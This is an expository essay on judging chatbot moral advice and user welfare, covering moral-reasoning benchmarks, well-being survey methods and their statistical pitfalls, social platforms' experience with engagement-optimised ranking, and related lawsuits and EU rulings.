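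To test whether the criteria favoured one side, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, which is good evidence that the criteria don't favour either conclusion. However, even careful experts met only part of what other experts had listed, so a middling score doesn't show that a model reasons badly. Because longer answers tend to meet more criteria, the researchers also added a version of the score that corrects for length.

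The 14 models they tested met an average of 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) blame much of this kind of shortfall on the criteria. MoReBench's instructions required each criterion to describe something most good answers would include, but Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% were too specific. After they had language models rewrite those, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They make a convincing case that the original scores were too pessimistic, though looser criteria are naturally easier to meet. On the revised test, a small model with about four billion parameters scored 89.0, close to the best models. This suggests that the test shows models can list the relevant considerations, but does little to distinguish good advisers from mediocre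 ones.

Noticing what matters may be the harder skill. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), six language models and a group of lay people analysed 12 published dilemmas, and 590 other people compared the analyses in pairs. No model did worse than the lay group on any measure. Based on GPT-4o's score for spotting morally relevant features, raters would prefer it to the human answer about 58% of the time. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded words and surrounded the important facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did worse than lay people at spotting what mattered, and raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the human answer only about 41% of the time, based on its score. The models are old, and the researchers had picked the best human answer for each scenario, but users' accounts of their quarrels are more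 like the second set than the first.

Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and raters did not prefer their answers to those of lay people. Either the philosophers reasoned no better, or the raters, who were lay people themselves, could not recognize the better reasoning.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up their worry that a model might copy the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. The distinction matters in practice because a model that has learned which answer people expect may fail on a case unlike those in its training data.

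Haas and colleagues propose testing models by changing one detail at a time. An article in UAB Reporter (2026), based on an interview with one of them, gives the example of lying to a spouse. The verdict should change if the lie is to protect a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Some models have failed easier tests. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could shift when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)". *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), which reviews 69 papers, also favours judging whether answers are reasonable and consistent over matching them to a supposed ground truth. Consistency is not enough, though, because a model can be consistently unfair.

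### What someone endorses on reflection

Developers could also judge an outcome by whether the user would endorse it after thinking it over. In one version of this, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. This corrects for hasty approval and relies on her own standards instead of the developer's. But she may use the extra time to come up with a better excuse, and a chatbot that guides her reflection can also steer her conclusions.

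An easier substitute is to ask raters to think further ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked 49 people in jobs such as teaching and counselling to rank replies to people who wanted more self-discipline. The raters most often favoured popular Reddit comments polished by a language model when asked which reply was best overall, but favoured polished GPT-4o replies when asked to imagine the person following the advice for several months. The group was small, the subject was not strictly moral, and the raters only imagined the results of following the advice. Still, the same people ranked the same texts differently because the question changed.

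Developers can also automate the reflection. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a team of language-model agents that compare intuitions with principles and revise both. The agents' advice scored highly for consistency and justification, but the system produced those scores itself, so they are not evidence that the person receiving the advice would endorse it.

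### A worked case

In one of the posts that Chen and colleagues used, the writer asks whether they were wrong not to tell their partner that they are a millionaire. The rest of this example is invented. A man has lived with his partner for two years without mentioning his money. They split the rent equally, and she has taken weekend shifts to pay her half. The chatbot tells him that he has done nothing wrong, because his savings are private and he can tell her when he is ready.

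Seventy of 100 forum readers agree with the chatbot, mostly because they think people should be able to protect themselves from partners who want their money. Four of five ethicists mark the answer down. They think the man was entitled to keep his bank balance private, but not to let his partner give up her weekends because of a false belief about what they could afford. Two weeks later, after trying to write down her side of the story, he still defends his silence in the first year but is ashamed about the shifts. He wishes the chatbot had asked about them.

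A developer would reward the answer if they trained on the vote and penalise it if they trained on the panel's judgement. Either way, the chatbot would not learn to ask the question that the man thought was missing, and none of the three judgements shows whether he told her.

The most defensible approach here is to score how the answer handles the dispute and leave its verdict out of the score. Raters could check whether the answer mentions the shifts, separates privacy from deception, avoids clearing him on his word alone and states that people disagree. The developer would need to confirm that readers and ethicists agree on these checks more than they do on the verdict, since otherwise the checks are another disputed label. When nearly everyone agrees on the verdict, as they would if he were secretly spending her savings, training on it is reasonable. The man's later opinion comes too late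 and is too easily influenced to use as a reward, but the developer could collect such opinions from a sample of users to see whether the checks reward the right answers.

This approach could produce a chatbot that never commits to anything. Chiu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32% of the criteria for helping someone through a dilemma, and in its reasoning it often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. The checks should therefore also require a practical suggestion, such as telling her before she agrees to another weekend of work.

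## Measuring welfare by asking people

A developer who wants to know whether users are better off can ask them. Economists have studied survey answers about happiness and life satisfaction for over fifty years, and the British government now uses them when it appraises policies. In these surveys people rate their own lives, whereas when they give a thumbs-up or answer a social platform's survey about a single post, they rate only the product.

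### Four ways of asking

The best-known questionnaire is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Diener, Emmons and colleagues published in 1985. It has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", and people rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35. *Measuring Subjective and Psychological Well-Being*, a page on Diener's site, describes 21 to 25 as slightly satisfied and 31 to 35 as extremely satisfied. The scale fits desire theories best, because people judge their lives by their own standards and one statement is "So far, I have gotten the important things I want in life". Diener and colleagues deliberately left out positive feelings and loneliness, so the user who fell out with her sister could score 28 and still feel low most evenings.

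The PERMA-Profiler is broader. It covers the five components of flourishing that the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. *The PERMA-Profiler* (Butler and Kern, 2016) describes three questions on each component and eight more on matters such as negative emotion and physical health. EdTech Books' *The PERMA Profiler* gives the example "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" People answer from 0 to 10, and each component's score is the average of its three answers. The list of goods makes this the closest match to an objective-list theory. But the questionnaire records how people see their relationships and achievements, so someone who wrongly believes her marriage is good can still get a high score for relationships.

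Loneliness scales measure one part of welfare. A widely used short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale has three questions, including "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Respondents answer hardly ever (1), some of the time (2) or often (3), so totals range from 3 to 9. Loneliness matters to a hedonist because it hurts, and to an objective-list theorist as a sign that friendship is missing. Suppose someone feels less lonely because she talks to a chatbot every night, but has stopped seeing her friends. Her score would improve, and the hedonist would accept that result, but the objective-list theorist would object that it misses the loss of her friendships.

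In experience sampling, researchers prompt a person at random times several times a day with a question such as "How happy do you feel right now?", answered on a scale from 0 to 100. They average the answers over a week or two. This comes close to Bentham's way of valuing pleasure, because longer pleasures show up in more answers and more intense ones get higher scores. The method suits hedonism but is of little use to someone who thinks welfare also depends on whether a person's beliefs are true.

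Anderson and colleagues recommend the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler for studies of language models, with optional follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers to evaluate models first, and to train models only after researchers had validated the measures for training.

### What it takes to show that a questionnaire works

A questionnaire is valid if its scores reflect what it is meant to measure. Researchers can't check the scores against welfare itself, so they have to judge validity from indirect evidence.

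Researchers usually check reliability first, since a score that is mostly noise can't measure anything. *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* reports an internal consistency of 0.88 to 0.89 for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, where 1 would mean that the five answers rose and fell together perfectly. Over four rounds of the survey, the stability of people's answers to each statement was only 0.55 to 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. Some of the change is error, but some presumably reflects changes in people's lives, which a good measure should pick up.

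The questions also have to cover the right things. Butler and Kern started with over 700 candidate questions and removed repeats and any whose relevance three expert raters disagreed about. They tested the remaining 109 on 3,751 volunteers and kept 15. The volunteers came from a website about happiness, so they may not be typical of chatbot users.

A questionnaire's scores should also correlate more strongly with measures of closely related things than with measures of other things. In one of Butler and Kern's samples, of 782 young adults, loneliness correlated more strongly with the relationships score (−0.58) than with the engagement score (−0.34), as expected. But agreement between questionnaires is weak evidence, because a person who likes to appear cheerful will do so on both.

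A better check on satisfaction ratings is whether they predict behaviour. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. It tested whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted the outcome better than income, education, marital status and other facts about the person combined. The margins were often small, but a number that people make up on the spot should not predict outcomes this well unless it carries real information.

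A questionnaire used to test a product must also detect changes of the size and speed that the product could cause. Scores on a scale that distinguishes contented people from miserable ones may barely change when someone has a better month. For example, the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" is reasonable for comparing two people, but a month of good advice is unlikely to change anyone's answer to it.

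### How answers can mislead

Two people who are equally well off may rate their well-being differently, one at 70 out of 100 and the other at 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* by asking 3,358 online workers to rate things that were the same for everyone, such as how dark a circle looked. People who gave these items higher numbers also tended to rate their own well-being higher, so some of the difference between people's answers comes from how they habitually use the scale. Some people also use only a few round numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicted who did this, and that this rounding made the apparent benefit of education to life satisfaction too small.

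People also remember their experiences selectively. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they kept the hand in for an extra 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain overall but ended less painfully. People tend to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. A chatbot that closed every conversation warmly could therefore make users remember the month more favourably even if it had gone no better. Experience sampling avoids most of this problem, although people may ignore prompts when they are busy or upset. The problem is less serious for desire theorists, because on their view a person's considered judgement of her life may matter more than the sum of her moments.

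A person's rating can also rise without her feeling any better. Suppose the user rates her life 4 out of 10 in the week her sister stops speaking to her, and 6 three months later. She may feel better, or she may have lowered her standard for a 6. Benjamin and colleagues note that researchers have usually read this kind of adaptation as a real change in feeling, though a change in how people use the scale could also produce it. Asking her to rate the same circle or the same fictional life both times would help distinguish these explanations.

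Finally, people give the answers they think are expected. They tend to report higher well-being to an interviewer than on a form they fill in alone. If a chatbot asks whether it has helped, users may say yes out of politeness, and they may do so more often with a warmer version. A randomised experiment comparing the two versions would not remove this bias, because the warmer version itself increases it. It is safer for someone else to send the survey and ask about users' lives before mentioning the chatbot.

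### Whether relabelling the scale can reverse a result

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, the average would depend on how far apart the answers are assumed to be. Suppose 100 users of each of two chatbots say how happy they are. Of the first chatbot's users, 10 say "not too happy", 70 "pretty happy" and 20 "very happy". Of the second's, 20, 45 and 35 give those answers. If the answers count as 0, 1 and 2, the second chatbot has the higher average, 1.15 compared with 1.10. But the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" may be the bigger one, and if the answers count as 0, 1.5 and 2, the first chatbot has the higher average, 1.45 compared with 1.38. Both sets of numbers keep the answers in the right order, and the survey provides no reason to choose one over the other.

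Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, showed that the problem can remain even when renumbering the answers cannot change which group ranks higher. In one example, 20% of group A are not too happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are very happy. In group B the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. Any numbering that keeps the answers in order gives group B the higher average, because it has fewer people at the bottom and more at the top. But each answer covers a range of feelings, and researchers often assume that the underlying feelings follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, if the boundaries between the answers are at 0 and 1, group A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and group B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Group B is happier on average but more spread out, so roughly the least happy 13% of group B are worse off than the least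 happy 13% of group A.

Now replace each person's happiness *x* with −e^(−*cx*), where *c* is any positive number. Everyone stays in the same order, but the bottom of the scale stretches. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

−e^(−*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2).

A larger spread lowers this average, and the effect increases with *c*. When *c* is 2, group A averages about −0.75 and group B about −0.77, so group A is now ahead. A similar formula reverses the ranking when the group with the higher mean has the smaller spread. Some rescaling will therefore reverse the ranking unless the two spreads are exactly equal, which almost never happens. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions that would allow a ranking without such assumptions. They say researchers could address the problem by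 tying the scale to some other outcome, but ask why researchers would not then study that outcome directly.

Critics of the argument mostly accept the mathematics but dispute which rescalings are believable. With *c* at 2, for example, a small gain at the bottom of the "pretty happy" range counts for about seven times as much as the same gain at the top. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the steps are to equal, since small departures may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Oswald's results suggest that the steps are fairly close to equal. The chance that someone would move, change jobs or go to hospital fell by roughly similar amounts with each extra point of satisfaction, although the pattern for separations was less even. This supports equal steps only if the chance of these events also falls evenly with how people really feel, which nobody can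 observe.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested more directly whether people treat the steps on a life-satisfaction scale as equal, using 1,268 British adults. They told half of them to treat the points as equally far apart and compared their answers with the other half's. They also had people rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10 before giving them in ordinary units, and asked some to draw how they used the scale. The four methods gave estimates between 0.105 and 0.151 on an index that runs from 0, when all the steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. But the methods gave different results for which steps were larger, so there is no standard correction to apply.

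The index can be used to check a particular result, such as the ranking of the two chatbots in the example. That ranking reverses if "pretty happy" counts for more than 1.2, which is 0.2 on the index. All four estimates are closer to equal steps than that, but not by much, so the second chatbot would probably keep its lead. However, the estimates come from eleven-point scales, and people may treat a three-point scale differently.

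In an updated version, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on well-being. About 25% of the results changed direction under some plausible relabelling, and about 60% did when any relabelling was allowed. Results from natural experiments were less fragile. Of those originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under every relabelling, whereas those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were easy to overturn. Comparisons of effect size were less robust than findings about direction. A developer can therefore have some confidence that a clear improvement is real, but much less confidence that it is worth, say, half as much as a pay rise.

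### Correcting for how people use scales

Benjamin and colleagues also try to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. They found that one person's ratings of the circles and other common items were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's, so two numbers can describe how each person uses a scale. A *shifter* moves all her answers up or down, and a *stretcher* determines how much of the scale she uses. Researchers can estimate both from the common items and use them to adjust the well-being results.

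Adjusting for differences in scale use made little difference to how life satisfaction varied with age, income and similar characteristics. It mattered more for freedom from anxiety, where the apparent advantage of married people fell from 4.7 points out of 100 to 3.1. After removing random error as well as differences in scale use, the researchers found less than half as much variation in well-being between people as the raw answers suggested. They estimate that only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all questions, so the adjustment is incomplete. Their sample was not representative. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) describes the paper as an interim version.

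A randomised experiment partly solves this problem because people with high and low shifters should end up in both groups in similar numbers. But it does not correct for stretchers. Suppose a chatbot makes one user 4 points better off and does nothing for another, an average gain of 2. If the first user has a stretcher of 1.5, she reports a gain of 6, and the average appears to be 3. Randomisation also fails if the product changes how people use the scale. A chatbot that calls every small success "amazing" might teach its users to give higher numbers, which would look like a gain in welfare. Developers could test for this change by including a few common items in the survey after the experiment.

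### How many people a test needs

Even a good questionnaire needs a large sample to detect a small effect. If each version of a product has *n* users who complete the survey, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). With *d* as the effect in standard deviations, this gives

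*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) therefore takes about 6,300 people for each version, and detecting one of 0.02 SD takes about 39,000. Butler and Kern found a standard deviation of 1.66 for overall well-being on the PERMA-Profiler, so on that scale these effects are 0.08 and 0.03 of a point out of 10.

Such effects are small, but a chatbot update is unlikely to have much larger ones. In the data from Benjamin and colleagues, unemployed people rated their life satisfaction about 8 points out of 100 lower than otherwise similar people in full-time work, or nearly 0.4 SD. A test could detect a difference that large with about 100 people for each version. But if an update harmed one user in twenty by that much and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD, and the test would need about 39,000 people for each version.

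These figures count completed surveys. If one user in ten replies, getting 39,000 answers for each version takes 390,000 invitations. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, and a larger sample would not fix that. Kaiser and Lepinteur's results also suggest aiming for a stricter significance level than 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD at the 0.1% level, a developer would need about 13,700 people for each version, more than twice as many as at the 5% level.

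Developers can reduce the number of people they need to survey. Surveying people before the test as well as after it lets them adjust for some of the existing differences between people, and if the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls by about half. Developers can also ask about something closer to the product. A chatbot's advice probably has a larger effect on whether two sisters are on speaking terms than on their satisfaction with life as a whole, though the developer then has to show that the narrower outcome matters for welfare.

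A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a test of this size for a major release, but hardly for every candidate version, because each would need tens of thousands of replies and weeks of waiting. Smaller developers may never be able to run one. Most routine product tests will therefore continue to rely on faster signals. Adding a short welfare survey to a routine test can give false reassurance. With 1,000 replies for each version, the test can reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or more, so an update could make users worse off by 0.05 SD even if the test finds no significant difference.

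## What platforms found when they optimised for engagement

Social media and video platforms have relied on fast signals for longer, and on a larger scale, than chatbot developers have. Their main signal is *engagement*, or what users do with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. They also track *retention*, or whether users come back, often by counting how many people open the app each day.

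Companies publish little of what they learn from their own experiments. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) give the fullest public account in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They combined company statements, leaked documents and academic papers with reports from a one-day workshop they held for 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Readers cannot check many of the numbers, because the platforms in the workshop are anonymous and few of the internal experiments have been published in full. Four of the ten authors worked at LinkedIn or Pinterest, and the group as a whole wants platforms to use more non-engagement signals.

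### How a platform ranks a feed

When someone opens an app, the platform has far more posts available than it can show. Its models predict how likely this user is to take various actions on each post. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. If it counted only likes and comments, the formula would be

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment).

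In this invented example, the weight on likes is always 1, and only the weight on comments changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if w₂ = 1 | Score if w₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Recipe | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Political argument | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the user sees the photo first and the argument last. Raising the weight on comments to 5 reverses the order, although the posts and the user have not changed.

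Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Platforms would like to know which weights keep people coming back for years, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find out. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Records of past use give more precise estimates, but they don't separate the effect of an action from the traits of the people who take it. For example, people who write long comments may return often because they were already keen users.

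A platform can "maximise engagement" through its ranking weights, its launch tests or its company goals. The weights determine which posts a user sees. A launch test is an A/B test of a change before release, and typically lasts one or two weeks. Company goals are broader measures such as daily users or revenue. Teams may also have goals for six to twelve months, which the company checks against a *holdout*, a group of users who don't get the team's changes.

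A platform's ranking formula can favour different things from the tests it uses to decide which changes to launch. A company could remove watch time from the formula but still release only the changes that raise watch time in tests. After enough launches, the feed would probably favour whatever people watch longest, even though the formula didn't include watch time.

### From clicks to watch time

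YouTube originally maximised clicks. Viewers click before they have seen the video, so a misleading title can attract as many clicks as an honest one. In 2012 YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that retention rose in the long run.

Workshop participants had seen a similar pattern elsewhere. Actions that take more time, effort or intent tend to be better signs that a user will return. For example, a long comment is a better sign than a short one, and saving a post or following its author is a better sign than a quick tap.

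YouTube also made watch time a company goal. According to the Partnership on AI, it tried from 2012 to 2016 to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. But watch time counts an hour the same whether the viewer was glad of it or regretted it. YouTube suppressed clickbait even when this reduced engagement, and from around 2015 it added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" to its ranking. It has not said exactly what these measures are, so outsiders can't judge how well they worked.

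### Comments, shares and "meaningful" interactions

Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. When it made "meaningful social interactions" its goal, it gave extra weight to posts that its models predicted would start conversations. This is like raising w₂ in the example above.

Facebook was willing to accept less use in the short term. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that related changes to the company's video product had cut time spent on the site by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or 50 million hours a day.

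However, people also comment on things that annoy them and share things without checking them. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In 2019 the company found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly reposted material that had already attracted a lot of engagement. An internal analysis in 2020 found that users were less likely to call a post "good for the world" if it was among the 1 or 2% with the widest reach.

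Several workshop participants had found that shares were a particularly poor guide to quality, especially when a post had passed through a long chain of people. The problem also seemed worse for politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also had special ranking rules for political and health content. The evidence doesn't show how much of the low-quality material spread because of the 2018 change, since popular posts could already have been low-quality before it.

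Studying only the posts that users saw can also create a misleading negative correlation between engagement and quality. Suppose the two are unrelated across all posts, and a platform shows a post if its combined score for both is high enough. Because less engaging posts then need higher quality to be shown, the more engaging posts that users see will be of lower quality on average. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the participants thought they had enough other evidence to conclude that engagement and quality often do conflict.

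### Quality scores

Platforms responded by adding quality scores to their formulas. A post's score is the same for every viewer and may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or a simple rule. Facebook, for instance, used raters' scores, fact-checkers' labels and data on how much traffic a website attracted.

The length of a test matters because a change's effect on engagement can reverse over time. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group, which did not get the change. Facebook did the reverse, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules. Switching off the rules against clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts,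 but after two years they were less active than other users.

A two-week launch test would probably have misled both companies. YouTube would have seen viewing fall and might have dropped a change that later increased it, and Facebook would have had a reason to abolish rules that helped keep its users. A likely explanation is that people click on junk as soon as it appears but take months to decide that a site is full of it. These are only two cases, and the published accounts don't give the size of the later effects. Both companies also measured use, so their results show that quality rules can be good for a platform over time, but not that users' lives improved.

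Engagement can indicate quality if a platform looks at who is engaging. Facebook found in 2020 that comments popular with people of differing politics tended to be better than those popular with only one side, for example by containing more helpful and respectful language. Twitter used a similar idea in Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts. The system favours notes that people on opposite sides of an issue find helpful, and the company's researchers found that such notes did better at correcting false information. This kind of ranking is harder for one angry group to dominate, but a correct statement that only one side accepts would do badly.

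### Asking users about a single post

Platforms have also asked people what they think of particular items. Facebook and Instagram have asked whether a post was "worth your time", and Facebook has also asked whether it was "good for the world". Cunningham and colleagues call these *item-level surveys*. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them.

A small number of very active users produce most clicks and comments, and campaigners can report or block posts to hurt their opponents. Surveys can avoid much of this distortion, provided enough people answer, because the platform chooses whom to ask and can sample users and posts at random.

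But a platform can survey users about only a tiny fraction of the posts it shows. It therefore trains a model on the answers to predict how every user would answer about every post, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula. Suppose the model predicts a 0.6 chance that the user in the earlier example would call the photo worth her time, compared with 0.5 for the recipe and 0.4 for the argument. If the weight on comments is still 5 and the survey prediction has a weight of 1, the photo scores 1.00, the recipe 0.95 and the argument 0.90, which puts the photo back at the top and the argument at the bottom.

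These predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. If both follow a bell curve, the model can pick which of two random posts a user would rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Even so, a weak predictor can be useful when a platform has many posts to choose from. Under the same assumption, showing only the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. The estimate holds only if the model is as accurate for the posts it ranks highest as for the rest. Several platforms said accuracy varied between users and between subjects, such as cats and politics.

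The wording of the question also affects the answers. Participants reported that people often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make others angry. Most people also choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. To address this, YouTube used a scale with one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

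"Worth your time" and "good for the world" also measure different things. Someone who enjoys a cruel joke may still think the world would be better without it, and only the second question lets her take the victim into account. But a company can choose a question because of the answers it expects. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey gave Facebook a more acceptable reason to demote the posts those measures flagged, but it did not independently test whether the measures were right.

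Results from using surveys are encouraging, although few are public. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but that other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

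Negative feedback is another promising signal. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when its ranking took into account which posts people were likely to dismiss by clicking the X, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. This fits OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer usually means something has gone wrong.

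### Whether changing the feed changed people's lives

Facebook compared the well-being of people with and without its "meaningful social interactions" ranking changes, but did not publish the result. According to an internal document, it surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, including some who had gone without the changes for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. In another internal test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%.

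The survey was large by the standards of such research. If Facebook had split people equally between the two feeds, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations (SD). If the holdout had only 10,000 people, the effect would have to be about 0.03 SD to have the same chance of being detected. The null result is therefore good evidence that the change, which Facebook had justified by its effect on well-being, had no large average benefit. But it doesn't rule out serious harm or benefit to a few people.

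Cunningham and colleagues conclude that other ranking changes have similarly small effects, typically moving well-being, political polarisation and other broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Their estimate draws partly on experiments by outside researchers. Even satisfaction with the platform is hard to shift, and one Facebook document described measures of satisfaction as often "too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

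Platforms may affect welfare in ways that feed experiments miss. An experiment that changes some users' feeds leaves their friends and the publishers they follow on the old system, so it doesn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. A publisher that writes angrier headlines because the algorithm rewards them will affect both the users whose feeds changed and those whose feeds didn't. The average effect can also hide large effects on vulnerable people. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. One response is to optimise for the people most at risk, as in a change to YouTube's recommender that targeted the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content.

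Narrow outcomes are easier to change than general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with other people by 2% but did not change general well-being. Another platform, which concluded that "a narrow scope works", said that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers to teenagers but found it difficult to raise overall well-being. For a chatbot developer, this suggests tracking specific problems, such as users regretting a message the chatbot drafted for them, alongside any general welfare survey.

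### The case for engagement

The companies' best argument for ranked feeds is that people keep using them more than chronological ones. Several platforms have kept some users on feeds that show posts mostly in order of time. These users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return, and the gap lasted for months or years. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In experiments in 2020, it fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

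On this view, coming back every day for two years is a considered choice, even if a single click may be a mistake. Using Instagram is voluntary, so people would eventually leave if the feed were full of rubbish, and the experiments with quality rules suggest that some do. A company that looks far enough ahead therefore has a commercial reason to give people what they value, and it can learn what that is from everyone's engagement, including that of people who never answer a survey.

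The experiments support only part of this argument. The ranked feeds also used quality rules and many other terms, so their results can't all be credited to engagement. The chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters too. More importantly, the argument treats retention as evidence of value, but people also return out of habit or because their friends are there. None of these experiments found that users' welfare rose along with retention. The experiments give good reason to prefer long-term retention to clicks as a business measure, but much less reason to use it as a measure of welfare.

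### The courts and the European Union

The dispute over what engagement measures has reached the courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to her. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages.

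American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said led people to use the products for longer and less intentionally. YouTube replied that it was not a social media platform. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied both companies' requests for a new trial, and both appealed in July. As of early December, there were no reports of a ruling on either appeal.

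No second verdict has followed. Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of another Los Angeles trial in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled in early November. In August, Meta had also reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, and agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. The deal cut short a federal trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Thousands of other lawsuits continue. A verdict about one young woman doesn't show how these products affect users in general, and the settlements leave the factual claims untested.

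European regulators have looked more closely at how the products work. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act and can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching it. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, naming features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long children spent on it at night. A company that maximised retention would count much of the same behaviour as success. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

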